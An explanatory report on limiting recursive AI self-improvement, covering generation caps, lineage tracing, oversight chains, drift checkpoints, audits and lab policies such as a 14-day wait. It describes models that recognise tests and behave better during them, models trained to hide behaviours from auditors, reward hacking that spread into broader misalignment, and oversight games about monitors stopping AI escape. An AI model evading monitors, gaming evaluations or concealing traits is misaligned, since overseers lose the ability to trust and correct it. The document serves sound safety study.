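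In self-play and preference training, a low cap often loses little improvement because most of the gain comes early. SPIN gained about five points over four rounds, 79% of it in the first two, and accuracy in the 15-round R-Zero run peaked in round four. But a four-round cap could have stopped AlphaZero almost as soon as it began, and there was little reason to stop it because the games it trained on had fixed rules. A low cap would make more sense for loops in which the model grades its own output, and a much higher cap, or none, for loops with an exact check.

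A cap that counts capability gains instead of rounds doesn't require defining a round. Outside evaluators could test each new model without seeing how the developer made it. But the measurement is very uncertain. METR's analyses of one capability index estimate Anthropic's recent pace at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier pace, so a cap set at one year of progress at the earlier pace might take effect after anywhere from four to eleven months. Benchmarks also stop showing gains once models get nearly everything right, and this cap would miss a trait that grows while capability stays level.

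A cap on generations without human direction resembles a red line that international scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. In Chen and colleagues' August study, people chose the goals but not the methods, so one auditor might call the resulting models human-directed and another might not. Direction is also a matter of degree. According to *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), Anthropic has disclosed that AI leads 26% of its AI research and development work.

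Since people still set the research priorities at Anthropic and OpenAI, this cap would barely slow either company now. It would slow them proportionally more as the rest of the work got faster. A week of human decisions would make a generation with 30 days of automated work about a quarter longer, but it would more than triple the length of one with three days of automated work.

### Where does one generation end?

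Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights over and over, and a system that keeps learning from its users has no natural stopping point. A cap on continuous training would therefore need an artificial boundary, such as a fixed amount of computing or a fixed distance from an anchor. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, separates two questions that a count can blur: whether a single update meets the safety requirements, and whether the requirements still hold after later versions have inherited that update and built on it. A developer could approve a thousand small updates one at a time without ever asking the second question.

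Developers can also make each round change the model more. In the idealised version of Roe and colleagues' continual DPO loop, three rounds with β at 1 raised a trait's odds from 2 times to 256 times those of the initial model. A lower β lets each round move the model further, and a single round with β at 1/7 would have the same effect. A cap of one round would therefore permit as much change as a cap of three, unless it also fixed β and the amount of training.

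Generations are also hard to count when a model has several teachers, because those teachers may have different numbers of ancestors. DeepSeek-V4, for example, learned from more than ten. One rule would count the longest chain. Human text would have a depth of zero, model-written text would be one deeper than the model that wrote it, and a student would take the depth of the deepest text it trained on. Under this rule, a single example from a model of depth four gives the student a depth of five, even if people wrote everything else.

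Another rule would take the average depth of the training text. If a share s of each generation's data comes from the previous model and people write the rest, then

average depth next = s × (average depth now + 1)

When s is one half, the average depth approaches 1 and never exceeds it, although the longest chain reaches 100 after 100 generations. When s is 0.9, the average approaches 9. The average is a better guide to the risk of collapse, which depends on how much human data comes in. For inherited traits, the longest chain is more useful, because a small part of the data may be enough to carry one. But a developer who trains on ordinary web text can't calculate either number, since nobody has labelled which pages a model wrote or which models that model learned from.

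### Can outsiders reconstruct a lineage?

For open models, the main records are the descriptions that developers publish on model-sharing sites. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Witness Overlap* that these descriptions can be incomplete, inconsistent or missing. For automated research, Ginns and colleagues propose a tamper-evident log written by a separate system rather than the model, with a copy kept outside the company.

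An auditor who has the weights can check much of such a record. Li and colleagues distinguish parents from children by the angles between models in weight space. Two models finetuned separately from the same parent usually move in nearly unrelated directions, so the paths from the parent to its two children form an angle of about 90 degrees. From one child, the paths to the parent and the other child form a narrower angle, about 45 degrees if both children moved equally far. To tell which of two models is the parent, the test measures the angle at each, using a third model from the same family, and picks the model with the wider angle. It correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs in a collection of 176 language models, and it put all five finetuning chains in the correct order.

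The test works only if the auditor already knows that the models belong to one family. For that step, Li and colleagues ran an existing test that compares only outputs. Its precision was 99.32% and its recall 91.25%, which corresponds to finding 146 of 160 true pairs with one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. Other methods have higher error rates or need more information:

- *TokenPrint* (2026) also uses only outputs. Its score ranks a pair from the same lineage above a pair from different lineages about 85% of the time.
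- *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) allows for several ancestors. With two true relatives among 50 candidates, it returned a list averaging 2.1 models and achieved 96% coverage. The experiments included lineages up to three models deep.
- *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the fact that later training examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones. A developer who recorded the order of the examples can test whether another model, or its text, derives from that training run, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

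Most of this work looks for models derived from another model's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) even labels a distilled student "negative", meaning unrelated to its teacher, because it inherits no weights. Distilled students are much harder to trace. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspected student with an earlier version of itself and measures which teacher's writing the student has become more likely to produce. In controlled tests, the method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students, and in a separate test the signal appeared after only 32 training examples.

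That result assumes that one of the candidates is the teacher. When Rawat and colleagues also had to decide whether the teacher was among the candidates, accuracy was 82.9% for new students of familiar teachers and 60.5% when the teacher was new to the test, where guessing would score 50%. For students of DeepSeek-R1, identification fell to zero when only R1's final answers were available, without its written reasoning. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, so the method would often fail on closed models. The method also assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training, but Rawat and colleagues describe today's lineages as already heavily entangled.

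Watermarks might help identify training text that a model wrote. A language model often has several suitable next words and chooses among them at random. A watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words to determine that choice, so anyone with the key can test whether a passage fits the pattern. Anthropic began marking Claude's text this way in August 2026. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that around 190 signatories had agreed to an EU code on marking AI-generated content. The mark is weak in short passages, factual text and code, and its absence doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Each company's key detects only that company's mark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is still in private preview, and text from some older models may lack the mark if a user changes the sampling settings, as someone generating training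 data might well do.

A student model can inherit a watermark from its teacher's text. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 students on watermarked mathematical reasoning and compared their writing with text marked under the true key and under decoy keys. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, their method detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on the shortest stretch of preceding text they tested and 45% when it depended on the longest, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the previous best method. Further training on unmarked text can weaken the signal. If a company used the same key for several models, detecting the watermark would not show which one was the teacher.

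Detectors that work without a key could in principle screen a whole dataset. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) checks text for a narrow vocabulary, few rare phrases and unusually consistent probabilities under several models. With careful calibration, the detector wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of human-style samples, against a target of 5%. With a simpler calibration, it flagged 21% of the legal, clinical and encyclopaedic samples. These tests were very small, and most of the "human" samples came from templates. The detector also can't show whether synthetic text is one generation from human writing or five. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) found that existing detectors of machine-written text failed to identify distillation data, though its own method did better.

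An auditor with access to the model's weights could check a count of continual-training rounds fairly well. Nobody outside the company could reliably check a count of synthetic-data rounds, and even the company would have to guess at the count for text from the web.

### Fewer generations mean bigger jumps

If a developer plans to reach a certain level of capability, a cap on the number of generations makes the capability gain in each generation larger. Each model then has to oversee a successor that is further ahead of it.

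Researchers at OpenAI saw the effect of step size in an early experiment (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). They finetuned strong models on labels from weaker ones. On chess puzzles, the students' accuracy levelled off as the gap between teacher and student grew. The researchers then tried bootstrapping, in which the weak model taught a slightly larger one, and each student taught the next through two intermediate sizes. This time, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student. But they concluded that simple bootstrapping would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

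Later results were similar. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) studied strong models that misbehave in cases their weak supervisor doesn't understand. Adding an intermediate model improved performance and reduced this deception, perhaps because it understood some cases that the weakest model did not, but some deception remained. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), a chain from a weak model through GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini partly protected the final model from its teachers' errors, but still degraded it too much.

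A student can outperform its supervisor partly because the two know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this idea to explain how a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. Successive models in a lineage share much of their training, so an extra step between them may add less than the same step between models from different companies.

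#### The best number of steps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out how many steps a chain of overseers should have. In their model, a trusted "Guard" tries to control a stronger, untrusted "Houdini". If the Guard succeeds, that Houdini becomes the trusted Guard for the next step. Both have Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

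1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where H and G are their ratings at the oversight task itself. These can differ from their ratings for general capability. A model that is equally good at everything else might still find it easier to spot a hidden flaw in code than to hide one.

In the simplest case, every extra point of general capability adds one point to both task ratings. Let D be the total distance in general capability, n the number of equal steps, and A the Guard's advantage at the task when the two models are equally capable. All n steps must succeed, so the chance of success is

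[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n

The table shows the results for a distance of 1,000 points:

| Steps | Size of each step | Guard's advantage 600 | Guard's advantage 200 | No advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9% | 1.0% | 0.32% |
| 2 | 500 | 41% | 2.3% | 0.28% |
| 4 | 250 | 61% | 3.4% | 0.14% |
| 6 | 167 | 62% | 2.7% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 100 | 58% | 1.2% | almost 0% |
| 20 | 50 | 44% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

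Small steps are easier to oversee, but each one is another chance to fail. When the Guard has a large advantage, the chance of failing at one step is roughly 10^((D/n − A)/400), and the total risk is about n times that. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best number of steps:

n = D × ln(10) / 400

That is one step for every 174 points. In a game that favours neither side, a player with a 174-point lead wins 73% of the time. For a distance of 1,000 points, the formula gives 5.8 steps, which agrees with the best result in the table. Engels and colleagues proved that one step is best if the Guard has no advantage, but the chance of success in that case is only about one in 300.

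To get realistic ratings, they had language models play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a hidden flaw in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to keep a simulated AI from escaping. They then calculated the chance of success for a total distance of 400 points, using the best number of steps:

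| Game | Estimated success at 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by tossing a coin, so the result for that game is less impressive than it looks. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, greater capability helped the overseer more than the opponent, so the best number of steps rose with the distance. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the opponent more, and the best number of steps was two over a middle range of distances and one beyond it.

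These are extrapolations from single-step games played by models instructed to deceive. The formula also treats the steps as independent. In a real lineage, a blind spot passed from each model to the next could make every overseer miss the same fault, and extra steps would then help less than the formula predicts. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or partly cancel out.

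Even so, the model shows why a cap on the number of generations can backfire. In the column where the Guard's advantage is 600, the chance of success falls from 62% to 41% if a cap of two generations makes the developer cover all 1,000 points in two steps instead of six. With a cap of three generations and steps no larger than 167 points, the developer must stop after 500 points, and the chance that all three steps succeed is 79%. The extra safety comes from accepting a less capable final model, so the rule has to limit the size of each step as well as the number of steps.

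## Can a check between generations detect drift?

A limit on the size of each step works only if developers can measure the step. They could do so at a checkpoint, before a new model writes training data, grades answers or runs experiments for the next one. The procedure has four stages:

1. Freeze the candidate. The developer stops training and saves the weights, along with the system prompt, the sampling settings and the amount of reasoning the model may do.
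2. Test the candidate for traits that would do harm if its successors acquired them.
3. Give a reference model the same tests and compare the results.
4. Let the candidate help train the next model, repair it and test it again, or discard it and return to an earlier saved model.

The frozen record should include the settings because behaviour can depend on them as well as on the weights. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, for example, the last students named the owl only when given the default system prompt.

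### Choosing the reference

Suppose each generation of a model flatters people one percentage point more often than the last, and the checkpoint raises an alarm at a change of five points. If the developer compares each model only with its immediate predecessor, the alarm never sounds, because the change is always one point. Comparing each model with the first one would trigger the alarm at the fifth generation. By generation 20, the model flatters people 20 points more often than the first did, but a comparison with generation 19 still shows a change of only one point.

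A test that could detect smaller changes between generations would need many more questions, because random error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Detecting a one-point change takes about 25 times as many questions as detecting a five-point change. Comparing each generation with a fixed reference instead lets the drift add up until an ordinary test can detect it.

Comparing each model with a fixed reference creates other work. Developers change many things on purpose, such as how readily a model refuses a request, so after several generations someone has to separate the intended changes from the unintended ones. The developer also has to keep the first model's replies so that any new judge can score them too. Otherwise, a change of judge could look like a change in the model. Comparing each model with its predecessor is still useful because it shows in which generation a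 sudden change happened.

To learn why a model changed, a developer needs a matched control, which is a model that goes through the same training without the suspected cause. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers from none to all. The control learned only from correct answers. Comparing the other models with it isolated the effect of the harmful answers but left out the effect of training on correct ones, which was sometimes large. After training on correct answers alone, a Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 points lower than the original's. For a Qwen model that answered without reasoning first, it was 31 points lower. A check between generations that used only the matched control would have missed these drops.

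### How many trials are enough?

Serious failures are usually rare, so measuring them takes many trials. To tell a failure rate p₁ from a higher rate p₂, each model needs about this many independent trials:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an unchanged model appears to have changed in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test misses a real difference of this size one time in five. For a doubling of the failure rate, the formula gives:

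| Failure rates | Trials per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

Missing one doubling in five is a lot for a safety test. Missing only one in 20 would require about 38,900 trials instead of 23,500. Both figures assume that the trials are independent. Kaplan asked most questions in six different wordings, and the similarity between the answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At worst, that would raise the requirement from 23,500 trials to about 70,000.

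Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a lineage never changes and each generation's test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 generations is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Testing ten traits instead of one makes false alarms routine. Preventing them with a stricter threshold requires still more trials.

A model can pass every trial in a check and still have a rare fault. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A teacher model with that rate would write about 10,000 faulty examples in a dataset of ten million.

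### A drift test that measures its own precision

Kaplan designed the October 2026 test to show how small a change it could detect. It has 30 questions on self-interest (whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs), 30 on accepting human oversight, and 35 harmful requests. Another model classifies the replies. Each model answers everything twice, and any difference between its two sets of answers is noise. On self-interest, two of 40 such comparisons showed a significant difference, the number expected by chance.

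The smallest change in self-interest the test could reliably detect was about three points for the Qwen model with reasoning on, and roughly 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. A five-point alarm would therefore be too sensitive for many of these measurements. Kaplan estimates that detecting a five-point change in the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions per trait.

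The table shows how much less often Qwen gave the aligned answer on self-interest than the control trained only on correct advice, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

The 75% model would have passed a check run only with reasoning on. If the developer then switched reasoning off to produce training data cheaply, the next generation would learn from a much worse teacher than the one that passed. Kaplan found little sign that the model reasoned its way to bad conclusions and then hid them. One possible explanation is that the medical examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it.

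A single overall score can also miss drift. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18. A checkpoint therefore needs a separate alarm for each important trait, even though having more alarms leads to more false alarms.

Kaplan tested models with eight and nine billion parameters after one round of deliberate finetuning. Nobody has yet reported using the test on successive generations.

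### Does the test resemble the model's work?

Whether a test detects a difference between models can depend on its format. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, and a second copy on documents about systems behaving badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

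On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models scored in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, the first two mostly scored alike, and the average scores of all three did not differ significantly on tests of agents. On one chat benchmark, the model trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour. A check that used only the multiple-choice questions might have rejected a model that behaved about as well as the others in realistic settings.

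Passing a model that has drifted is more dangerous than flagging one that hasn't. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

The tests should therefore include the job the candidate is about to do. If it will grade answers, the developer can test it on answers with known faults. If it will run experiments, the developer can check whether it reports a failed one honestly.

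### Audits for faults nobody has named

Fixed questions can only detect drift in the traits they cover. An alignment audit is more open-ended, with a person or an agent questioning a model and looking for anything wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such audits work on 56 models, each deliberately built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained not to admit to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

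The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped less.

Results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool reached 87% on one group of models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. Gains were much smaller for models that had learned from example conversations, a method closer to how a student learns from a teacher's replies.

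A stronger agent might do better than Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. But the test was otherwise easier than a real checkpoint, because the agent knew there was something to find and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use in 746 transcripts. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest.

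These scores measure what models can do when asked, not whether a model thinks about being tested unprompted or acts on it. Evidence on that is mixed. In Kaplan's experiments, the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. Kaplan also cites a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

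Test recognition is especially troublesome when it improves from one generation to the next. Suppose an old model and a new one both misbehave in 10% of real tasks. The old model also fails 10% of tests, but the new one recognises half of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. It therefore fails only 5% of tests, and the checkpoint shows an improvement even though behaviour in real use is unchanged. Developers can reduce this problem by drawing test material from real use and measuring test recognition at each checkpoint.

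### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool built from two copies of a model. One copy describes the model's activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate.

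Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the tool's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The tool reported test awareness in only two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

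The descriptions also contain many false details, though broad themes and claims that recur at neighbouring words are more reliable. Nobody can check directly what a model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the tool reported less awareness when they made a scenario more realistic, and it did. Using the tool across a lineage is harder because it starts as a copy of the model it describes. A new base model would need a new tool, so the measuring instrument would change along with the model.

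Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards practical monitoring of this kind. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading models' outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The British government's AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques.

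Developers also need a reference for internal measurements. In the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice, Kaplan found that a measure of power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its level in the fully harmful model, even though the answers given after reasoning looked normal. But training on correct advice alone had already moved the measure about twice as far as the harmful advice then moved it. Without this matched control, a developer could have mistaken a harmless change for a dangerous one.

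*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in its base version. This comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in tests that included models with traits acquired through subliminal learning. The method suits a lineage built by repeatedly finetuning the same base model, because a base model trained from new random weights has no matching neurons to compare.

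### Using an older model as the examiner

Developers could have an older, better understood model examine a newer one. The older model has a longer record of use and cannot have learned anything from its successor. Kaplan argues that a judge weaker than the candidate can still detect drift. If the judge makes the same mistakes when it scores both generations, those mistakes largely cancel in the comparison.

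Missed failures still make the test less sensitive. Kaplan's classifier recognised 77% of the medical answers known to be harmful. If a judge also missed 23% of failures, the test would need about 30,500 trials, instead of 23,500, to tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000.

False alarms increase the number of trials needed far more when failures are rare. If the same judge also flagged 1% of good answers, these false alarms would greatly outnumber the real failures, and the developer would need about 300,000 trials. If people check everything the judge flags, the number falls back to 30,500, with about 330 answers to read per model.

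More trials cannot help detect drift if the new model's failures are harder to recognise. Suppose the judge catches 77% of the old model's failures but only 38.5% of the new model's. If the true failure rate doubles, the measured rate stays the same.

The older model may also share blind spots with the newer one, especially if it wrote some of the newer one's training data. A judge model from another company would be less likely to share them, though it could have its own.

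### When every checkpoint misses the same fault

If a checkpoint catches 80% of faults, five in a row should miss only 0.2^5 of them, or about 0.03%. This assumes that every fault has a fresh 80% chance of being caught each time. Suppose instead that the tests can never detect one fault in ten, and catch each of the others 89% of the time. A single checkpoint still catches 80% overall, but the results soon diverge:

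| Checkpoints | Faults missed if each check is independent | Faults missed with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

After five checkpoints, the shared blind spot leaves about 300 times as many undetected faults as the simple multiplication suggests.

The audits by Sheshadri and colleagues show how much detection can vary between faults. Their default agent identified a behaviour involving animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but one involving deference to users in only 17 of 64. When the agent also received transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent, the figures were 37 and 41. If separate runs on the same behaviour are independent, two audits would give these chances of success:

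| Audits | Animal welfare | Deference to users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default agent once | 94% | 27% | 60% |
| Default agent twice | 99.6% | 46% | 73% |
| Default agent once, agent with Petri transcripts once | 97% | 74% | 85% |

The second audit adds about twice as much when it uses a different method from the first. Developers could therefore change the judge, the type of task or the auditing tool between checkpoints, while keeping one fixed set of tests for comparison with the first model.

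### Repair, or return to a saved model?

When a candidate fails, repairing it is usually cheaper than discarding it, but each repair gives a faulty model another chance to pass. If a faulty version has a 20% chance of passing, and five independent repair attempts all leave the fault in place, the chance that at least one of the resulting versions passes is 67%. The developer should therefore record every attempt and keep some tests out of the repair process. The repair method also matters. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they examined for making models forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it.

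A developer who decides to go back to an earlier model may need to go back more than one generation. In the flattery example, the drift triggers the alarm at generation five, but generation four already has four of the five points of drift. Going back to the first model removes all of it but also loses five generations of improvement. A sudden fault is easier to locate. If it first appeared somewhere in a series of 16 saved models, the developer can test one near the middle, rule out the half that cannot contain the starting point, and repeat. Four rounds are enough if the tests reliably detect the fault. Before relying on an older model, the developer should also run the newer tests on it, even if it passed its own checkpoint.

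After restoring the weights, the developer must also trace the faulty model's data, grades and code through the rest of the lineage and remove them, which requires complete records. The cause of the drift may still remain. If the developer repeats the same training from the first model, flattery will again rise by a point per generation and set off the alarm after five generations.

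## What limits have laboratories and lawmakers adopted or proposed?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. This is the closest any laboratory rule comes to a compulsory stop between generations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents the wait as a first step towards a legal limit on the speed of self-improvement. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks developers must now slow down enough to steer it safely.

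### The terms of the wait

For the first 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in full and criticises it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, and Amodei calls the wait an experiment, not a permanent commitment. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

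Amodei would like the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially. He doesn't object to companies using models to write data filters and speed up calculations on their chips, as they have for years. He wants to prevent "full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement without any human intervention or understanding. The wait is meant to draw a line somewhere between those existing uses and full RSI.

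A wait also limits how fast a lineage can grow. If every model must be 14 days old before it helps build the next, the lineage can gain at most 26 generations in a year. A 60-day wait lowers the maximum to six, and a 90-day wait to four. The 14-day wait would therefore matter most if automation made generations much quicker. Suppose one generation takes 90 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Any number of generations would fit into 180 days without a wait, but no more than 12 would fit with a 14-day wait.

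The commitment does not require a model to pass any test, so a model with an unnoticed fault can start work on day 15. The waiting period also starts only after training. OpenAI's team reportedly used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's training, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's wording would rule out something similar.

The exemption for safety work leaves a larger gap on values. Claude Sonnet 5 was doing safety research when it created alignment training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The exemption would presumably allow a new model to do the same from its first day, even though writing examples of good conduct for a successor is one of the most direct ways to pass on values.

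Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory in January. That condition makes the postponement more like a checkpoint than the 14-day wait is, although Anthropic will judge its own progress. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

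### Six generations, 84 days

Häggström objects that 14 days is far too short. Suppose that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude are enough to produce a system Anthropic can no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days then total 84 days, less than three months. He considers even that optimistic, because fewer generations may be enough and research may continue during each wait.

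Research would in fact continue with the previous model, so each wait costs less than its full length:

time lost = length of wait × (1 − research speed with old model / research speed with new model)

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does, a 14-day wait delays research by 4.7 days, and six waits delay it by 28. If it makes research three times as fast, six waits delay it by 56 days. The delay would reach the full 84 days only if research stopped during the waits.

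Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar conclusion with a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the group's modelling to estimate the delay to two earlier milestones:

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
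|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

These estimates share a source, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. By this measure, the six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities even less, by only two or three days, because other research continues during the pause. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

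In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time. Lifland is more positive about the 14-day version, calling its effect "non-negligible" and valuing the chance to practise the technique, but would prefer a longer wait. Amodei defends his proposals by arguing that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

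The 14-day wait is therefore even weaker as a way to postpone powerful AI than Häggström's figure suggests. It could still be worth having if people used the time to find faults they would otherwise find too late.

### What testing fits into the wait?

Some recent outside evaluations and reviews give an idea of how long such work takes:

| Work | Time | Within 14 days? | Within 60 days? | Within 90 days? |
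|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days | Just | Yes | Yes |
| Outside review of an Anthropic risk report | 30 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models | 11 weeks | No | No | Yes |

The first of these was a preliminary look at how well the model could do AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Its own tests included an open-ended research task and a contest in training a small language model quickly. An evaluation lasting ten business days usually takes exactly two weeks, so a developer that began one on the first day of a two-week period would have no time left to act on the results.

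Rarer faults take longer to measure. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 agent tasks at once, each lasting eight hours. The 23,500 trials needed to tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000 would take about eight days. For rates ten times lower, the 235,000 trials needed would take about 78 days. More processors would shorten both tests, but a test that uses two-week tasks would still take at least two weeks.

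Fixing a fault may take less time than testing for one. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of aligning the early Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. A 14-day wait therefore leaves time to fix a known fault, but much less time to find an undiscovered one.

### Thresholds for automated research

The large laboratories also publish frameworks that tie safety measures to what their models can do. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

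OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, set comparable thresholds:

| Framework | Trigger | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models can replace all research staff, or progress doubles | Work towards security, monitoring and alignment goals, and publish risk reports with outside review |
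| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model is worth a capable mid-career research engineer to every researcher | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress accelerates substantially, or a model can do the work of any AI research team at Google at similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

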